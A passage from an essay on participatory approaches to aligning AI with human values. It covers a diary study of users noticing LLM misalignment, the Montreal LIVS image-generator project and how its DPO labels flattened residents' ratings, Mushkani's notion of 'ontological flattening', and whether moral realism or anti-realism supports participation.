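Their designs went well beyond better prompts. One participant imagined a world map showing which countries an answer drew on, with a compass for steering the model elsewhere. Another wanted sliders for trading one value against another. Participants also proposed a daily limit on use and a library of shared prompts. Arzberger and colleagues group the proposals into four roles for users: adjusting the model, making sense of it, deciding when not to use it, and developing shared norms with other users.

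The diaries are good evidence that users supply facts developers need. A company could detect invented references by checking its logs, but it couldn't tell from a log that someone who asked broadly about slavery wanted more than American history. The diaries are weaker evidence of moral insight. The participant who objected to recruiting people in crisis was applying a principle that any research ethics committee would recognise, so her contribution was to discover that a model had argued against it.

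Arzberger and colleagues report that people experienced misalignment less as an ethical violation than as a breakdown in a task or a conversation. The study's broad definition of misalignment probably encouraged this, because people could record any response that felt slightly off. The participants were a small group of academics, and nobody built the interfaces, so it isn't known whether the interfaces would help. Participants also struggled to identify the value behind an episode and to turn that value into a design, and several proposals remained vague.

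Arzberger and colleagues themselves also worry that making users responsible for correcting a model as they use it passes some of the developer's work to people who may lack the time or the wish to do it. They want this kind of participation to be optional, and they hold developers responsible for harmful defaults whether or not users take part.

### From 634 concepts to one label per pair

A project in Montreal shows what can happen to participants' knowledge when it is used to train a model. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations, including groups for disabled people, immigrants, women and LGBTQ+ residents. They wanted to train an image generator to draw streets, parks and squares that residents would find inclusive, so that people without design training could picture and debate proposals for their city.

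In six workshops, 28 residents looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions. Their descriptions yielded 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages, which the researchers merged into 35 interim criteria. In a further workshop and 34 interviews, participants ranked and refined these into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

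Residents also worked with computer scientists and architects to write 440 descriptions of public spaces, and a language model produced about 2,900 more. The researchers generated images from these descriptions, and 18 annotators compared the images in pairs. For each pair, the annotator saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, because rating all six had proved too tiring. Annotators answered by moving a slider, which recorded −1 if they strongly favoured the left image, +1 if they strongly favoured the right one and 0 if they were neutral. The dataset contains 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images, and the researchers used 35,510 of the comparisons for training.

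They trained the model with direct preference optimization, which needs one preferred image in each pair. If an annotator's answers on the three criteria conflicted, the image favoured on two of the three was treated as preferred. Suppose someone who uses a wheelchair finds the left image slightly safer (−0.1) and slightly more comfortable (−0.2), but the right image far more accessible (+1). Her answers average about +0.23, which favours the right image. But the left image wins the majority vote two to one, so the model learns to produce more images like it, even though she found it far less accessible.

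| Step | What was left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Merging and ranking the concepts | Six criteria | Differences between concepts under the same heading |
| Comparing images | Ratings on up to three criteria | The other three criteria, and anything a still picture can't show |
| Making training labels | One preferred image per pair | Neutral answers, conflicts between criteria and strength of feeling |
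| Training | One model | Differences between residents |

Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), reports that residents were neutral in 1,100 of 2,100 new comparisons between the trained model's images and the original model's. In the rest, they preferred the trained model's image 700 times and the original's 300 times. The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating. It did not consistently draw ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs, although the residents' definitions of accessibility and inclusivity had mentioned them.

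A planner could probably have written down the six criteria without meeting anyone. The residents' contribution was mostly in the 634 concepts, and the later steps removed much of that detail. The project didn't compare its model with one trained on experts' criteria, so we can't tell how much participation improved the images. Two annotators who joined late and missed the workshops had no clear preference for the trained model. The workshops may have taught the other annotators what to look for, or made them more loyal to the project, but two people are too few to tell.

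Mushkani treats the neutral answers as informative. An annotator may be neutral because the picture leaves out a fact she needs, such as whether the people in a square would welcome her. She may like both images equally, which is a preference. Or she may be torn between two goods, such as bright lighting for safety and a quiet corner for comfort, and this may call for a moral judgement. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike or had visible flaws, but for inclusivity and diversity they remained common even when the images were distinct and free of visible flaws. Mushkani infers that people contest these values and recommends deliberation. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because one person's neutral answer isn't a disagreement with anyone, and inclusivity may be hard to see in a picture.

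### When simplification becomes flattening

Mushkani later used his own project as a test case for a more general criticism. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses "ontology" for a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. He argues that a model can offer many different outputs and still impose a single ontology on everyone, for instance by treating accessibility as something visible in a photograph. He calls this "ontological flattening" and diagnoses it only if four conditions hold:

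1. The original concept depends on context or history, or people contest it.
2. The system fixes it as a restricted category, measure or rule for combining answers.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, or the system treats it as noise.
4. The people affected have no real way to contest or revise the result.

Mushkani accepts that every model simplifies. He considers simplification legitimate if the system has a limited purpose, its designers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent and alternatives, and the people affected can appeal or ask for a revision. For example, a city could reasonably use six criteria to compare sketches of a park, as long as residents could add a seventh and nobody presented the scores as a complete account of what makes a park inclusive.

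By this test, the Montreal dataset does better than the model trained on it. Residents chose the criteria, and anyone who studies the data can still see the neutral answers, but the training labels left them out. Mushkani also finds the evidence incomplete on whether residents have any lasting say over how others revise or use the system. He suggests training on each criterion separately, or teaching the model how often people were neutral. Both are sensible remedies, but nobody has tested them on this data, and Mushkani presents his cases as illustrations, not proof that his proposals work.

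The fourth condition, the right to revise, makes flattening a charge about power as well as knowledge. If two cities use the same model with the same labels, but only one lets residents appeal, the same information is lost in both, yet only the city without appeals is guilty of flattening. The knowledge argument could therefore support at most the first three conditions, and the right to revise needs support from the arguments about justice or power.

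Mushkani also limits what participants may put into a system. He writes that a model of public space should not equate the presence of marginalised people with danger. Yet a resident who feels unsafe near homeless people may be reporting her feelings accurately, so more careful elicitation wouldn't remove the problem. Mushkani excludes her view by appealing to rights. Whether such a standard could be true, and not just widely accepted, is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgements are.

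### Who took a position on moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Anti-realists deny this. Some believe moral statements express attitudes and don't describe anything. Relativists believe moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person, and error theorists believe all moral claims are false. Constructivists, whom some philosophers class as realists and others as anti-realists, think moral truth depends on what people would accept if they reasoned under suitable conditions. Habermas's discourse ethics, which Yetim wanted to add to value-sensitive design, is close to constructivism.

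Few of the people who developed participatory methods took a position on whether moral truths exist. Friedman and Kahn came closest to moral realism when they claimed in 2003 that moral values have a standing independent of who upholds them. The later proposition that certain values are universally held is instead an empirical claim about what people value. Ehn used Wittgenstein's philosophy to explain skill, not morality. Haraway's commitment to a real world covers facts like the missing ramp, but doesn't by itself commit her to moral facts.

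The more recent authors also leave the question open. Arzberger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that situated values rest on "a normative basis" and gave act utilitarianism as an example, without saying whether any such basis is true. They don't return to the question in the diary study. Smart and colleagues asked 13 questions about each of the 94 papers they reviewed, and none was about whether moral truths exist. Mushkani cites Isaiah Berlin's view that human goods can be real and legitimate but incompatible, but takes no position on realism.

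Berlin's view matters here because people easily confuse pluralism about values with relativism. Smart and colleagues do so when they define pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then add that pluralism recognises values as culturally relative. Someone can accept that definition without thinking that values are culturally relative. She may think that safety and openness are both truly good in a park, but that no design can provide as much of both as people would like. Residents who choose different trade-offs between the two need not be mistaken, and their disagreement doesn't show that there is no truth about what is good.

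### The arguments under realism and anti-realism

If realists are right, a participant's moral judgement can be evidence of the truth, as a witness's statement can be. How much it is worth depends on the witness. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out what follows for groups. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people each judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

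$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, this falls to about 16%, much worse than a single member would do alone. People who share a prejudice don't judge independently, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation suggests.

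Realism therefore supports consulting people on moral questions only if they are likely to judge well, and it could equally support consulting a panel of philosophers. Standpoint theorists offer a reason to expect good judgement from people who have suffered a particular harm, since those people have had cause to think about it. Wylie's two points imply that a developer would have to show that participants are likely to judge well on each question, rather than assume it.

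The knowledge argument still has force if anti-realists are right. The resident can still tell the developer that the road beside the data centre floods and that she would prefer a park. She can't offer evidence of a moral truth that holds whatever people think, but she can show the developer that its plans conflict with its own commitments. Similarly, if a company promises to respect disabled people and then releases a model that draws public squares without ramps, it has made a mistake by its own standards, and a wheelchair user may be the first to notice.

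The justice argument begins with the moral claim that people ought to have a say in decisions that substantially affect them. A realist can believe this claim is true, but realism alone doesn't establish it. A realist who is an act utilitarian, for example, would give people a say only when doing so produced more happiness than the alternatives, such as letting an expert decide alone. An anti-realist can adopt the principle as a commitment and act on it just as firmly as a realist.

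What the anti-realist can't do is derive the principle from anti-realism. The tempting argument goes like this:

1. No moral claim is true independently of what people think.
2. People's moral views differ.
3. So developers ought to give everyone a say.

The conclusion contains an "ought" that doesn't follow from the premises. A developer interested only in profit could accept both premises and consult nobody. The argument also needs the premise that everyone's views deserve a hearing, which is itself a moral commitment. Anti-realism doesn't justify the developer's choice either, because the absence of moral truths doesn't entitle a developer to decide alone.

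Relativism can even count against inclusion. If an action is right whenever the local culture approves of it, then excluding women from a decision is right wherever the culture approves of it. A relativist may reply that all cultures ought to respect dissenters, but that would be a moral claim meant to hold everywhere.

The power argument also starts from a moral claim, that the imbalance between those who control a system and those who have to live with it should shrink. Realists and anti-realists can accept this claim on the same terms as the principle of justice. The argument's most doubtful premise, that taking part shifts control, is factual and doesn't depend on any theory of moral truth. For example, whether residents can veto a data centre depends on planning law.

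Realism doesn't entitle realists who feel sure of their moral views to keep control for themselves. A doctor may know which treatment is best and still need the patient's consent, because being right about what to do doesn't give someone the authority to do it. A realist can therefore want to share power with people who will sometimes choose badly.

For an anti-realist, participation can't reveal an independent moral truth, but it may help make a choice legitimate, so that people who would have chosen differently have reason to accept it. Whether it does depends on how the process works and whether participants already regard one another as equals. Residents who hear one another's reasons and then take a binding vote on a park may accept a result they voted against. Even if every moral question had a true answer, a survey that the developer can ignore would only record respondents' attitudes.
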